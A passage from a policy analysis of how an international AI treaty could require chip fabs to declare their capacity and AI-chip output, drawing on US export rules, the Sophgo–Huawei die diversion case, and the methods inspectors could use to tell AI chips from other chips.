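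The OECD does not publish a count at 28, 7 or 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* allows a partial count for the finest processes, since it lists TSMC's newer plants by process and location.

| Line | Logic fabs covered | Main companies | Main locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | Four TSMC sites, plus Samsung and Intel plants | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, United States, South Korea, Ireland |
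| 7 nm | More than at 5 nm, fewer than 48 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | As at 5 nm, plus China |
| 16/14 nm | About 48 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC, GlobalFoundries | Taiwan, United States, China, South Korea |
| 28 nm | 48, plus an unknown part of the 244 that make older logic | All of the above and many smaller chipmakers | Taiwan, China, Japan, United States and others |

The count also depends on what the parties call a fab. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan is one site with eight phases, four for 5 nm and four for 3 nm, and each phase is a large production line. Across its four sites at 5 nm or below, TSMC had 12 phases in production or starting up by mid-2026, with two more due to start before the end of the year. TSMC itself lists nine fabs for 30-centimetre wafers, six in Taiwan and one each in Nanjing, Arizona and Kumamoto. A treaty that counted sites would let a company double its production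 in Tainan without adding an entry to the list. Declaring each phase would fix that and settle how to count linked buildings.

The scheme's cost depends most on whether the threshold is set at 16/14 nm or 28 nm. Three-quarters of the fabs that can make logic chips at 20 nm and above also make other kinds of chips, and some of these fabs supply chips for car parts and household appliances. Chinese companies alone were planning or building capacity for 810,000 wafer starts per month at these nodes, three times as much as Japan and Germany together. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 28 nm in one of its clauses.

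Nvidia's V100, its main data-center chip of 2017, shows roughly what a line at 16/14 nm would gain. TSMC made it on a 12 nm process. It performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,000, so matching the peak speed of one H100 would take about eight V100s. Its die is 815 mm², which gives a performance density of about 2.5, and it falls outside 3A090 altogether. A fab at 16/14 nm can therefore make useful AI chips, but it needs several times as much silicon for the same performance, and its customers pay for far more electricity. A line at 28 nm would add fabs whose chips would be slower still. Most of the benefit comes from covering 7 nm and below. Extending the line to 16/14 nm adds a margin of safety but means declaring a few dozen more fabs.

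### What a list of capable fabs would give the parties

A fab is easier to find than a data center because it is a large building that takes years to finish. TSMC announced the second phase of its Phoenix site in December 2022 and expects it to start production in the third quarter of 2027. Work on the Dresden fab began in August 2024 and was still under way two years later. Each wafer goes through some 5,000 steps on machines from a small number of suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed in its 2023 rule that equipment exporters usually keep staff at a customer's fab to help run the machines. A secret fab would therefore need those suppliers, as well as its own workers, to keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart think that building a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that international rules with protection for whistleblowers might be enough to detect one.

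Koopmanschap and Barten go further, regarding covert production of frontier AI chips as infeasible today because the plants are too complex and too large. But as developers learn to train dangerous systems with less computing power, older and smaller fabs become sufficient to break an agreement, and these are easier to conceal, which affects which fabs should be declared. They also recommend tracking chipmaking equipment, though they expect hidden data centers to evade inspectors well before hidden fabs do.

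The record in China is a reason for caution, because the OECD found that commercial databases sometimes added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press had reported them. The OECD believes that China's real capacity is higher than its own estimate. Intelligence agencies may have known more than the databases showed. Even when a fab is known, its process is much harder to observe. A satellite can show a new clean room and its cooling plant, but not whether the wafers inside are at 28 nm or 7 nm. Upgrades also leave few traces. TSMC has been converting some of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, reusing 85% to 90% of the tools. Outside observers can therefore check whether a declared list of sites is complete, but they need access to check the processes at those sites.

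The second reason to declare fabs is that they outlast the chips they make, which is why Scher and colleagues worry more about factories. If Anyone Builds It, a website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a treaty text that turns this concern into a rule. Sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, while sales of chipmaking equipment would not. According to the same text, even a complete ban on new AI chips would require monitoring to confirm that the fabs had closed or were making only other chips. An output trigger would be useless under such a ban, since every honest state would have nothing to declare.

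The clearest advantage of declaring every capable fab comes when inspectors find one that is not on the list. Suppose satellite images and a former employee point to an undeclared plant running 5 nm wafers. Under an output trigger, the state can reply that the plant makes phone processors and did not have to be declared. The other parties would then have to prove that it had made AI chips, perhaps months earlier. Under a capability trigger, failing to declare the plant is already a violation, whatever it made.

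The parties could check the list. If the MATCH Act passes, American agencies will compile their own list of advanced Chinese fabs every year, possibly with a classified annex, and Washington could compare it with a Chinese declaration. Inspectors could also visit the declared sites. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs, including checks that a plant has the capacity its operator claims, as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes inspecting data centers the way nuclear inspectors check facilities, by visiting during construction and comparing the site with its declared design to rule out hidden rooms or pipes. The same visits would suit a new fab, where an inspector could record each phase and linking bridge before production starts.

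Few proposals go this far. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for AI agreements and found that six would track chip production, but only three included fab inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is one text that covers fabs directly. It lists surveillance for new fabs, inspections of existing ones, and shutdowns that other states could verify from satellite images and electricity use. But most of this literature assumes that inspectors already know which fabs matter, and does not say what should oblige a state to declare them.

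### The burden on fabs that make no AI chips

Most of the fabs on a capability list would have little to do with AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's production of 3 to 5 nm logic in 2025. A 5 nm declaration threshold would therefore have covered roughly eight times as much wafer production as those designers used. At 16/14 nm the ratio would have been higher. The owners of phone, car and laptop chip fabs could reasonably ask why they should host inspectors because of chips they don't make.

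The figure is becoming outdated for the most advanced processes. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and may take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. At that share, almost every 3 nm fab would have to declare under either trigger, and the extra burden of a capability trigger would fall on fabs running older processes.

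A short declaration would address most of the complaint about paperwork. It could contain the fab's name and location, the range of processes it runs, its maximum wafer starts per month and whether it makes any AI chips. Much of this information is already for sale. *World Fab Watch*, a quarterly spreadsheet from the industry's trade association, SEMI, covers more than 1,600 fabs and pilot lines. For a company such as TSMC, which publishes the processes planned for each new plant, an annual form would add almost no work.

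Inspectors would also have to verify the declarations. Visiting each of the 48 fabs twice a year would take 96 visits, while an output trigger would require fewer than 40, because fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. That difference is small for an international agency, but it would grow quickly at 28 nm, where the list could run to a couple of hundred fabs. The burden of inspection is therefore a good argument against a line at 28 nm but a weak one against a line at 16/14 nm or below.

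A capability trigger suits packaging and memory plants better than logic fabs. The four chip designers in Epoch AI's data used more than 90% of CoWoS advanced packaging and of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, by value. Nearly every plant able to do this packaging already works on AI chips, so rules based on capability and on output would list almost the same sites. TSMC has 11 advanced packaging facilities in Taiwan, so adding them all would be a small burden.

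### Yields, customers and recipes

Chipmakers closely guard three kinds of information: the share of chips on a wafer that work (the yield), their customers' identities and orders, and their process recipes and machine settings. How much of this a declaration would expose depends on what it contains. Wafer starts reveal nothing about yield, because the number, as the OECD defines it, doesn't depend on yield, die size or chip type. A capacity figure doesn't identify customers either, and a statement that a fab makes no AI chips reveals only that its customers aren't buying AI chips from it.

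A definition based on tools would reveal much more, because a complete list of a fab's machines would help a rival infer how many layers the process exposes with EUV and which steps limit output. This is another reason to prefer a trigger based on the transistor type or the finest metal spacing, since rivals can already find both by examining the chips the maker sells.

The thin declaration doesn't give enough information to convert capacity into a number of chips. To estimate how many AI processors 20,000 wafer starts could yield, an inspector needs the die size and the yield, which the operator wants to withhold. The parties could agree on a fixed assumption, such as 50 good processors per wafer, and accept that the result would be too high for some fabs and too low for others. This rough estimate of maximum output would be good enough for judging how large a breakout might be, but a poor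 basis for a cap on production.

Visits raise a harder problem, because an inspector on the factory floor can see the equipment and perhaps the screens that control it. TSMC runs its large sites through one system that standardises recipes, tool settings and yield management, so a leak from one fab could expose methods used at all of them. The usual remedy is managed access, in which the host covers sensitive equipment, chooses the route and limits what inspectors may record. Scher and colleagues point to a stricter version from the Cold War. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former production plants and weighed and scanned the vehicles that left.

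That precedent is of limited help because a missile stage is too big to hide in a car, whereas fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25. At 50 good processors per wafer, one box that a person can carry holds 1,250 AI processors. Weighing the box would not show whether the wafers held AI chips or phone chips. Inspectors at the gate could check a declaration that a fab has shut down, because nothing should leave it. At a working fab, they would need to go inside, at least to sample wafers. Managed access could limit what they see there, but some exposure would remain.

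The third reply is to declare only aggregate figures. The OECD publishes its data only as totals for each economy, because it could not otherwise keep the co-operation of industry and its data suppliers. This shows that detailed figures can be collected under a promise of confidentiality, but national totals would not work well as a treaty declaration. TSMC runs most of Taiwan's advanced logic fabs, so a total for Taiwan would be close to TSMC's own figure. Inspectors also could not check a national total against what they saw at any one plant. The better compromise is to send figures for each site to a small inspectorate and publish only totals. Its success would depend on how well the inspectorate kept the site figures secret.

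None of these replies addresses the objection that China would probably press hardest, which is that the government receiving its declaration would also be deciding which Chinese fabs to deny equipment. If China declared a 7 nm line at a particular address, it would give the United States the evidence it needs to restrict that site, and the MATCH Act would require American agencies to look for such evidence. The OECD notes that some Chinese chipmakers already have little incentive to be clear about their technology and capacity. Keeping the declaration confidential from competitors would not help, because China has more reason to fear the United States seeing it. To get an honest list from China under a capability trigger, the United States would first have to promise not to use declared information in its export controls, or relax those controls for parties in good standing.

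## Schemes that declare the fab and then count its chips

China fears that a list of its fabs would become a list of export control targets, and each detail on the list adds to that fear. A third scheme limits the detail. Every fab that could make AI chips declares itself, but only a fab whose chips pass a performance threshold has to declare how many it makes. The phone fab in the earlier example would declare its capacity and the kinds of chip it produces. The mixed fab would also declare the 250,000 AI chips it makes each month.

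Under this scheme, the parties also do not need to set a minimum quantity of AI chips or a rule for when a fab leaves the list, as they would if output triggered declaration. The fab is listed regardless of its output, so a test batch of AI chips only adds a small number to its next report.

### Potential producers in a draft treaty

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of any facility "producing or potentially producing AI chips". Inspectors would therefore go to the phone fab before it had made any AI processors. They would track each new AI chip from production to a monitored data center. Any plant they could not yet monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. If a covered plant closed or switched to other work, they would supervise the change before leaving.

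The count of chips has to be exact because the draft's limits on AI training are low. It bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week at peak 16-bit speed, and 10^24 in about two years. The mixed fab makes 16 AI chips in under three minutes, and inspectors could not detect a leak that small from a list of fabs alone.

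The draft is vaguer about what an AI chip is. It defines an advanced computer chip as one made on a 28 nm or finer process, and treats AI chips as a specialised subset. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and would leave the exact definition to the agreement's technical body.

The 28 nm figure therefore limits which chips could ever count as AI chips. Whether every 28 nm plant must accept inspectors depends on how the technical body reads "potentially producing". A wide reading would cover a couple of hundred fabs, because even a plant that makes 28 nm chips for car engines could produce slow AI processors if somebody designed them. A narrow reading that stopped at 16/14 nm would cover about 48. The difference is too large to leave to officials after the treaty is signed, since a state that expected the narrow reading might refuse the inspections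 required by the wide one.

The draft's optional cap on yearly output would require fabs to report earlier. If the parties only want to trace chips, a fab that takes its first AI order in March can report it in the next regular declaration. Under a cap, world production could already have exceeded the limit by then. The fab would have to give notice before starting the first wafers so that the council could fit them into the year's total.

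Baker's 2023 report on nuclear verification instead proposes that states declare their AI chips and the machines that make them. This would cover chips that companies have already sold, which a declaration of production misses, and lithography machines outside any listed fab, such as those in a warehouse or research laboratory. The other parties would have a good way to check the declared extreme ultraviolet machines, because ASML is the only seller and knows where it delivered each one.

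A plant's machines are a poor guide to what it makes, however, as SMIC's 7 nm lines show. Baker's obligation would work best as a check on a declaration of fabs. If a state's declared machines could process a much larger number of advanced wafers than its declared fabs start, the other parties would have a reason to ask where the remaining machines are.

### The American presumption

Under American export law, a chip's status already depends first on the process used to make it, then on the chip itself. Customers could misstate a chip's performance to a foundry that had no easy way to check. BIS (2025) therefore requires foundries, and companies that package chips on contract, to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip until an authorized party shows otherwise.

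The presumption covers every logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and every logic chip with non-planar transistors. BIS ties "16/14 nanometer" to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap so that a company can't escape the presumption by renaming its process. A chip in this class is presumed to be a 3A090.a chip designed or marketed for data centers, which denies the foundry the exemption for gaming chips. Unless the foundry or packager can overcome the presumption, it has to meet every licence requirement that applies to an Nvidia H100, even for a phone chip.

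The simplest way for a foundry to have a chip treated as unrestricted is to get a data sheet or other attestation from a trusted designer showing that the chip's TPP and performance density fall below the 3A090.a thresholds. BIS trusts two groups of designers, approved and authorized. It has vetted the approved designers and published their names. The initial list had 33 companies, 25 of them American, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Tesla. Authorized designers have not gone through that vetting, but they must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and agree to let the foundry report on them.

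The other way out is for the company that packages the chip to attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company can be the foundry itself, if it does the packaging outside Macau and the embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packagers. Because the packager handles the finished product, it can see whether a customer has joined several modest dies into one powerful chip.

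BIS estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. The formula gives 114 billion for the H100's die, assuming about 140 million transistors per square millimetre (a round figure for a 5 nm process), whereas Nvidia's count is 80 billion. Real designs don't fill every part of the die as densely as the process allows, so the formula tends to overcount and can catch chips that are actually below the threshold.

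The area at which a chip reaches 30 billion shrinks quickly as processes improve:

| Process | Transistors per mm² (rounded) | Die area that reaches 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 30 million | 1,000 mm² |
| 7 nm | 90 million | 333 mm² |
| 5 nm | 140 million | 214 mm² |
| 3 nm | 200 million | 150 mm² |

Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 mm², so a single 16 nm die never reaches the test's limit. The test mainly affects chips at 7 nm and below and packages with several dies. At 3 nm, the limit is close to what ordinary products reach, because phone processors are often larger than 100 mm² and laptop processors are larger still.

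BIS allowed for some of this growth by raising the limit to 35 billion transistors for chips shipped in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, but only for packages without HBM. The limit for packages with HBM stays at 30 billion. This condition separates the two uses fairly well, since most data-center AI chips need HBM and phone and laptop processors don't use it. The wording gives no figure for 2028.

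A treaty could follow these steps in the same order without imposing the same penalty. For example, the formula gives a network switch chip with a 250 mm² die on a 5 nm process 35 billion transistors, although the chip does very little of the arithmetic that neural networks need. Under export law, a start-up without trusted status that designed this chip would need a licence. Under a treaty, the same mistaken presumption would only require the fab to add one number to its declaration, so the parties could accept more false alarms than an export agency can.

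### The quarterly reports

The January 2025 rule also created a small declaration system, in section 743.9 of the export regulations. Every quarter, a foundry reports to the US government on the restricted or presumed restricted chips it has sold to authorized designers. For each kind of chip, it lists the designer, the product, the model number if known, and the quantity sold. The report is due within a month of the quarter's end.

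BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design and package them. The same reasoning favours having fabs do the reporting under a treaty. A handful of foundries can describe the orders of hundreds of customers, and an inspectorate would need to build a relationship with each foundry only once.

The foundry attaches a form with 21 questions about the designer to each report. Some are about the company, such as whether it lacks a website or shares an address with a military site. Others are about the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for a company of that size or the price is well above the market. If the foundry answers yes to any question and can't explain why, it has to investigate further before going ahead. BIS estimated that the new reports and applications would add 1,704 submissions a year and take 385 hours. That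 is about 14 minutes each, which can hardly include finding the answers.

These reports come closer than any other existing rule to a count of AI chips at the fab, but they leave out most of the chips. A foundry doesn't have to report sales to approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. The reports also cover sales instead of production, so they omit wafer starts and chips that the foundry has finished but not delivered. BIS exempted the approved designers because it wanted to watch the customers it knew least. A treaty would have to remove the exemption, because the best-known designers order the most chips.

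To become an approved designer and qualify for lighter reporting, a company tells BIS which advanced logic chips it expects to design, with their performance and intended uses, and agrees to on-site reviews by US officials. The government can withdraw the status. China would not let American officials into its design companies, but an international inspectorate could similarly offer shorter declarations to companies that accept visits.

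### Fewer ways out in 2026

Chinese designers could not use their own attestations, because BIS keeps a company off both lists if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. They had to rely on the transistor count, and therefore on the packager. In February 2025 the Chinese trade press reported that TSMC had paused shipments of chips at 16/14 nm and below to Chinese designers whose packaging company was not on the approved list. If the reports were right, TSMC held back phone and car chips along with any AI processors, because it sorted orders by process and packager. A designer could get deliveries restarted by moving its packaging to an approved company.

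The rule was due to tighten for designers in allied countries on April 13, 2026. From that date, a designer would count as authorized only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. Six days before the deadline, BIS (2026) postponed the change to December 31, 2026. A designer that applies on the last day will stay authorized until late June 2027, and will then need either full approval or a packager's attestation.

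The second change was much harsher. It came in the November 2026 rule that introduced the licence for remote access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule will "reduce the number of pathways" open to designers in places where the United States requires a licence for AI chips. The rule also gives the government oversight of companies that use fabs in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the outcome depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule took effect on November 19.

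According to 이 (2026), in the Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager no longer helps a designer with a base or a parent company in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only an attestation from an approved or authorized designer still helps. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

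| Who vouches for the chip | What they confirm | Position from January 2025 | Position after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | TPP and density below 3A090.a | Open to designers that BIS has vetted | Still open |
| Authorized designer | TPP and density below 3A090.a | Open to designers from Taiwan and mostly allied countries | From 2027, open for 180 days after applying for approval |
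| Foundry that packages the chip | Transistor count below the limit | Open whatever the designer's country | Closed to designers from countries of concern and the five added countries |
| Approved packager | Transistor count below the limit | Open whatever the designer's country | Closed to designers from countries of concern and the five added countries |

Chinese designers therefore need a licence. In 2025 Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, launched the XRING O1, a 3 nm phone processor with 19 billion transistors. A packager could have cleared this kind of chip under the old rule, but a foundry now has to treat it as a restricted AI chip whatever its performance. The rule began as a capability test followed by a performance test, and for these customers only the capability test remains.

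A Singaporean designer with no Chinese owner is better placed because it can apply for approval. It still has to wait for an American committee to decide, and the committee can weigh Singapore's export controls as well as the designer's own record.

The industry complains that this hurts honest companies. 이 reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor route, and that its closure worries Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. These concerns were published within days of the rule and reflect feared losses of orders, not measured ones. Morrison Foerster expects major implications for a broad set of industries and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns with BIS, which is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

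The ownership test is the part least worth copying in a treaty, because a treaty between two countries can't rest on one government's distrust of the other country's chip designers. Each side would need the same right to clear its ordinary chips, preferably by a measurement that the other side's inspectors could repeat. Die area and process meet that condition better than a company's name on a list.

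### A two-layer declaration, worked through

Suppose that a treaty requires a monthly declaration from every fab with a logic process at 16/14 nm or below. It borrows the two tests of 3A090.a as its performance line, without the exemption for gaming chips. An invented fab runs two processes and makes five products. The first layer of its declaration gives its size:

| Process | Capacity (wafer starts a month) | Wafers started this month |
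|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| 16 nm | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The second layer has one line for each product, with its transistors estimated from the rounded densities above. Only products above the performance threshold, or presumed to be above it, need a count.

| Product | Process | Die area | TPP | Density | Estimated transistors | Number declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 5 nm | 110 mm² | 300 | 2.7 | 15 billion | None |
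| Data-center AI processor | 5 nm | 800 mm² | 16,000 | 20 | 112 billion | 200,000 |
| Gaming chip | 5 nm | 300 mm² | 3,000 | 10 | 42 billion | 300,000 |
| Small computing die, packaged elsewhere | 5 nm | 100 mm² | 1,200 | 12 | 14 billion | 500,000 |
| Car controller | 16 nm | 80 mm² | 20 | 0.25 | 2.4 billion | None |

The AI processor is above the line on TPP alone. The gaming chip is above it because its TPP is over 1,600 and its density is over 5.92. The phone processor and the car controller are far below both thresholds, so the fab gives no quantity for them, and the customers' sales stay private. The fab could also write "below 1,600" instead of their exact TPP. The other parties need to know only whether a chip is above the line, and the exact figure might reveal a product that its designer hasn't announced.

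The small die's TPP of 1,200 is below the threshold, but the customer takes the dies to another company for packaging, and four of them in one package would have a TPP of 4,800. The fab can't tell how many dies will go into each package, so it follows the American presumption and counts all 500,000 until the packager declares the finished product. If the packager reports that each die goes alone into a factory camera, the fab can stop counting them.

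The packager's report would have to include TPP and density as well as transistor count. Two of these dies in one package have 28 billion transistors, below the American limit of 30 billion, but the package's TPP of 2,400 and density of 12 put it above the performance threshold. Transistor count is a convenient screen for a foundry that can't measure performance, but it doesn't always agree with the performance threshold.

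Using both layers, the other parties can add up the fab's output. The three counted products total 4.7 billion TPP a month, or about 297,000 H100-equivalents, and the AI processor accounts for two-thirds of that total. The other parties can also estimate how much the fab could produce. At 50 good AI processors per wafer, the 5 nm line could make a million a month, five times what it makes now.

They can also check the two layers against each other, even though the fab hasn't disclosed its yields. A wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm², 197 of 300 mm² or 640 of 100 mm². Even if every die worked, the declared chips would need about 5,400 wafers, so if the fab had declared only 5,000 wafer starts at 5 nm, the figures alone would show that the declaration was false.

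The check is weaker in the other direction. The fab started 18,000 wafers at 5 nm, and as many as 12,600 of them could hold phone processors, as the fab implies. If they held AI processors instead, they could yield about 800,000 undeclared chips, and nothing in the declaration would show it. Inspectors who sampled the wafers would expose this lie, because an 800 mm² die is easy to tell from one of 110 mm².

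## Whether anyone at the fab can tell an AI chip

A fab can easily tell a large die from a small one, but an output trigger depends on whether a chip's performance is above the threshold, which is harder to judge. A foundry often has only its customer's word for that. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but Huawei still received millions of TSMC dies through another company's orders.

### The Sophgo order

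Huawei designs a series of AI processors called Ascend. TSMC made the Ascend 910 until 2020, when the United States cut Huawei off from foundries that use American technology. Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, was not on the American list when it placed its order. Sophgo could therefore order advanced dies from TSMC as long as they stayed below the performance thresholds.

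In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, the successor to the 910, and found a die made by TSMC. It matched a chip that Sophgo had ordered. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Until then, reports had credited SMIC with making the 910B, including a Tom's Hardware article that compared photographs of the dies. The photographs showed how many AI cores the chip had, but not which company had made it.

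Estimates of the number of dies differ by almost a million. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million in the South China Morning Post. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about the same number, according to 3DTested.

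A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, 665 mm². If every die worked, making 2 to 3 million dies would have taken 25,000 to 37,500 wafers, less than two months of output for the phone fab in the earlier example.

Most published figures for the 910B are at least 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,120 and a density of 7.7. Either number is enough to put the chip in 3A090.a. The American threshold therefore already covered the Sophgo order, and the failure was in applying it. At that TPP, the gap of a million dies between the low and high estimates is equivalent to about 320,000 H100s. Outsiders who had the finished processor could identify the die, but they were much less able to count the dies.

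TSMC did have some clues. Taiwan News cites Heim's observation that the chips were designed for AI applications. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* says Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. Comparing new orders with old ones might have alerted TSMC, though Huawei had since changed the design and reduced the number of cores.

The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported that the penalty could reach twice the value of the unlawful sales. Cao's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025) reported that it was unclear how and when the case would end.

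### Why BIS stopped relying on stated performance

Under the October 2023 rule, having more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign to foundries that a chip was probably above the threshold, whatever the customer said. In the January 2025 rule, which introduced the presumption that advanced logic chips are restricted, BIS admitted that this sign was inadequate. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors also exceed the 3A090 limits, and foundries had nothing to check the customer's statement against for those chips.

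The reference to HBM also limited the warning, because a bare die has no memory attached when it leaves the fab and the foundry has to know how somebody else will package it. A customer could order a die just under the transistor limit and hire another company to join several into a restricted product. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Even a foundry that knew each die's exact performance would have underestimated the processor's performance by half.

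The loophole for bare dies remained in doubt after the Sophgo order. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some lawyers could argue that foundries no longer had to vet unapproved designers outside China before sending them unpackaged dies. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes a letter in which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to rule out that reading. He attributed Huawei's supply in 2023 and 2024 to exports of this kind. The November 2026 rule kept the presumption in place.

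A foundry that packages a chip in-house still has only part of the information it needs to tell whether the chip is for AI. Its contract may forbid it to analyse confidential material such as the design file, the set of drawings from which it makes the chip. BIS says that performance is hard to assess even from that file.

The H100 shows one reason for this. It has about 270,000 active units that can each multiply and add 16-bit numbers once per clock cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, they perform the 989 trillion operations per second from which its TPP is calculated. An analyst can count the units in a drawing, but the clock speed also depends on voltage, cooling and the settings the seller chooses. A chip with 90,000 such units would have a TPP of about 5,270 at the H100's speed, which is above the 4,800 threshold, but about 4,610 if it ran an eighth slower, at 1.6 billion cycles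 per second.

BIS concluded that its controls would work better if they relied on facts a company can verify. A foundry knows the process node because it ran the process, and it can determine the transistor count by exchanging information with the packager.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the American industry, objected that the transistor count is less simple than this suggests. Only the company that packages the chip can check the total, not one that just tests it. The rule also required the packager to attest to the count before the foundry shipped the wafers, when the packager had only a planned design to go on. Chips also contain "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but make etching and polishing more even, and the rule did not say whether to count them. The association wants lighter rules for its members, but a treaty would face the same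 practical problems.

TSMC continued to check chip performance for some Chinese customers until November 2026. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says that TSMC could examine a design's computing power and other features to decide whether export controls applied. Some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using its 7 nm process when the new rule took effect. Their chips may have been below the performance threshold, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. TSMC now generally limits these customers to 28 and 40 nm, without HBM or advanced packaging, unless they have a licence. It also examines their shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, so its checks have shifted from the chip towards the company ordering it.

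### What an inspector could observe

The treaty could give an inspectorate rights that TSMC lacked by requiring every foundry contract to allow inspection. Inspectors could then legally open design files, but it would still be difficult to work out a chip's speed from them, and the physical evidence is more useful.

The manufacturing process is the easiest fact to establish about a die. As with a capability trigger, a laboratory can measure it on a sample, and rivals learn little from the result. An operator could mislabel a batch but could not make a 5 nm die look like a 28 nm one. However, phone processors are made on the same lines, so the process shows only that a die could belong to an AI chip.

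Die area separates many of those phone processors from AI chips. An inspector can measure it with little more than a camera, because the pattern of dies is visible on the wafer. Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor measures about 107 mm², according to 3DTested, less than a sixth of the area of the 910B's die. Measuring a die reveals the size of an unreleased product but not its function. A chip designer could avoid detection by splitting an AI processor into small dies, and die sizes also change for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² where the 910C had two of 665 mm², probably because smaller dies give a better yield. Server processors and network switches also use large dies, so area cannot prove that a chip is meant for AI.

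Die area and process together give a maximum transistor count, as in the American formula. Finding the actual count requires the design file or the packager's help, and a rival could learn from it how tightly the designer has packed the circuits. A designer who wanted to stay under a limit could claim that much of the die is dummy transistors, but the maximum is harder to dispute.

Repeated multiplier arrays are much stronger evidence of a chip's purpose. To find them, an analyst strips the metal layers off a die and photographs the circuits underneath. The Ascend 910, for example, has 32 AI cores in four clusters, according to Tom's Hardware. Phone processors, graphics chips and some telecoms chips also contain multipliers, so the analyst has to measure how much of the die they fill. Scattering the arrays among other circuits would make them harder to recognise but would also slow the chip.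 The photographs also expose the chip's whole floor plan, which matters most to the designer before the product goes on sale.

Connections for HBM are another strong sign. Each stack needs more than a thousand data lines, so a die that connects to HBM has dense blocks of contacts along its edges. These contacts also show how many stacks the product will use, which competitors would like to know in advance. However, a designer can put the contacts on a separate die, as AMD did in its MI300 processors, where the computing dies sit on top of the dies that connect to the memory. Groq's first AI chips used no HBM and kept their data on the processor. An inspector who finds the contacts can therefore be fairly confident that the die is for data-center computing, but a die without them could be for data-center computing too.

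Test records come closest to measuring performance. Machines touch probes to each die on a finished wafer and record which dies work and, for many products, how fast they run. The records also contain the yield, one of the foundry's most valuable secrets. Test records are easy to falsify, and a customer can have the wafers tested elsewhere. An inspector could instead choose some dies and watch the test, though wafer tests are meant to find manufacturing faults and may never run the chip at full speed.

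Taking sampled chips apart combines most of these checks. TechInsights (2025) completed its package and die analysis of the 910B in 2024 and its initial analyses of the 910C by August 2025, without help from Huawei. A laboratory can do this with a finished package and run another specimen to measure its speed, but with a bare die it cannot know what the packager will add. The method exposes nearly everything about the design, so companies would want a neutral laboratory and a ban on keeping the images. The host's best defence would be to control which specimens the laboratory receives.

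The commentary to the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It is more optimistic. It acknowledges that AI chips and phone chips share processes but calls the chips themselves "easily differentiated", because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. That is right for most finished products today. For example, an opened H100 package is easy to tell from a phone processor. The commentary also acknowledges that designs will change.

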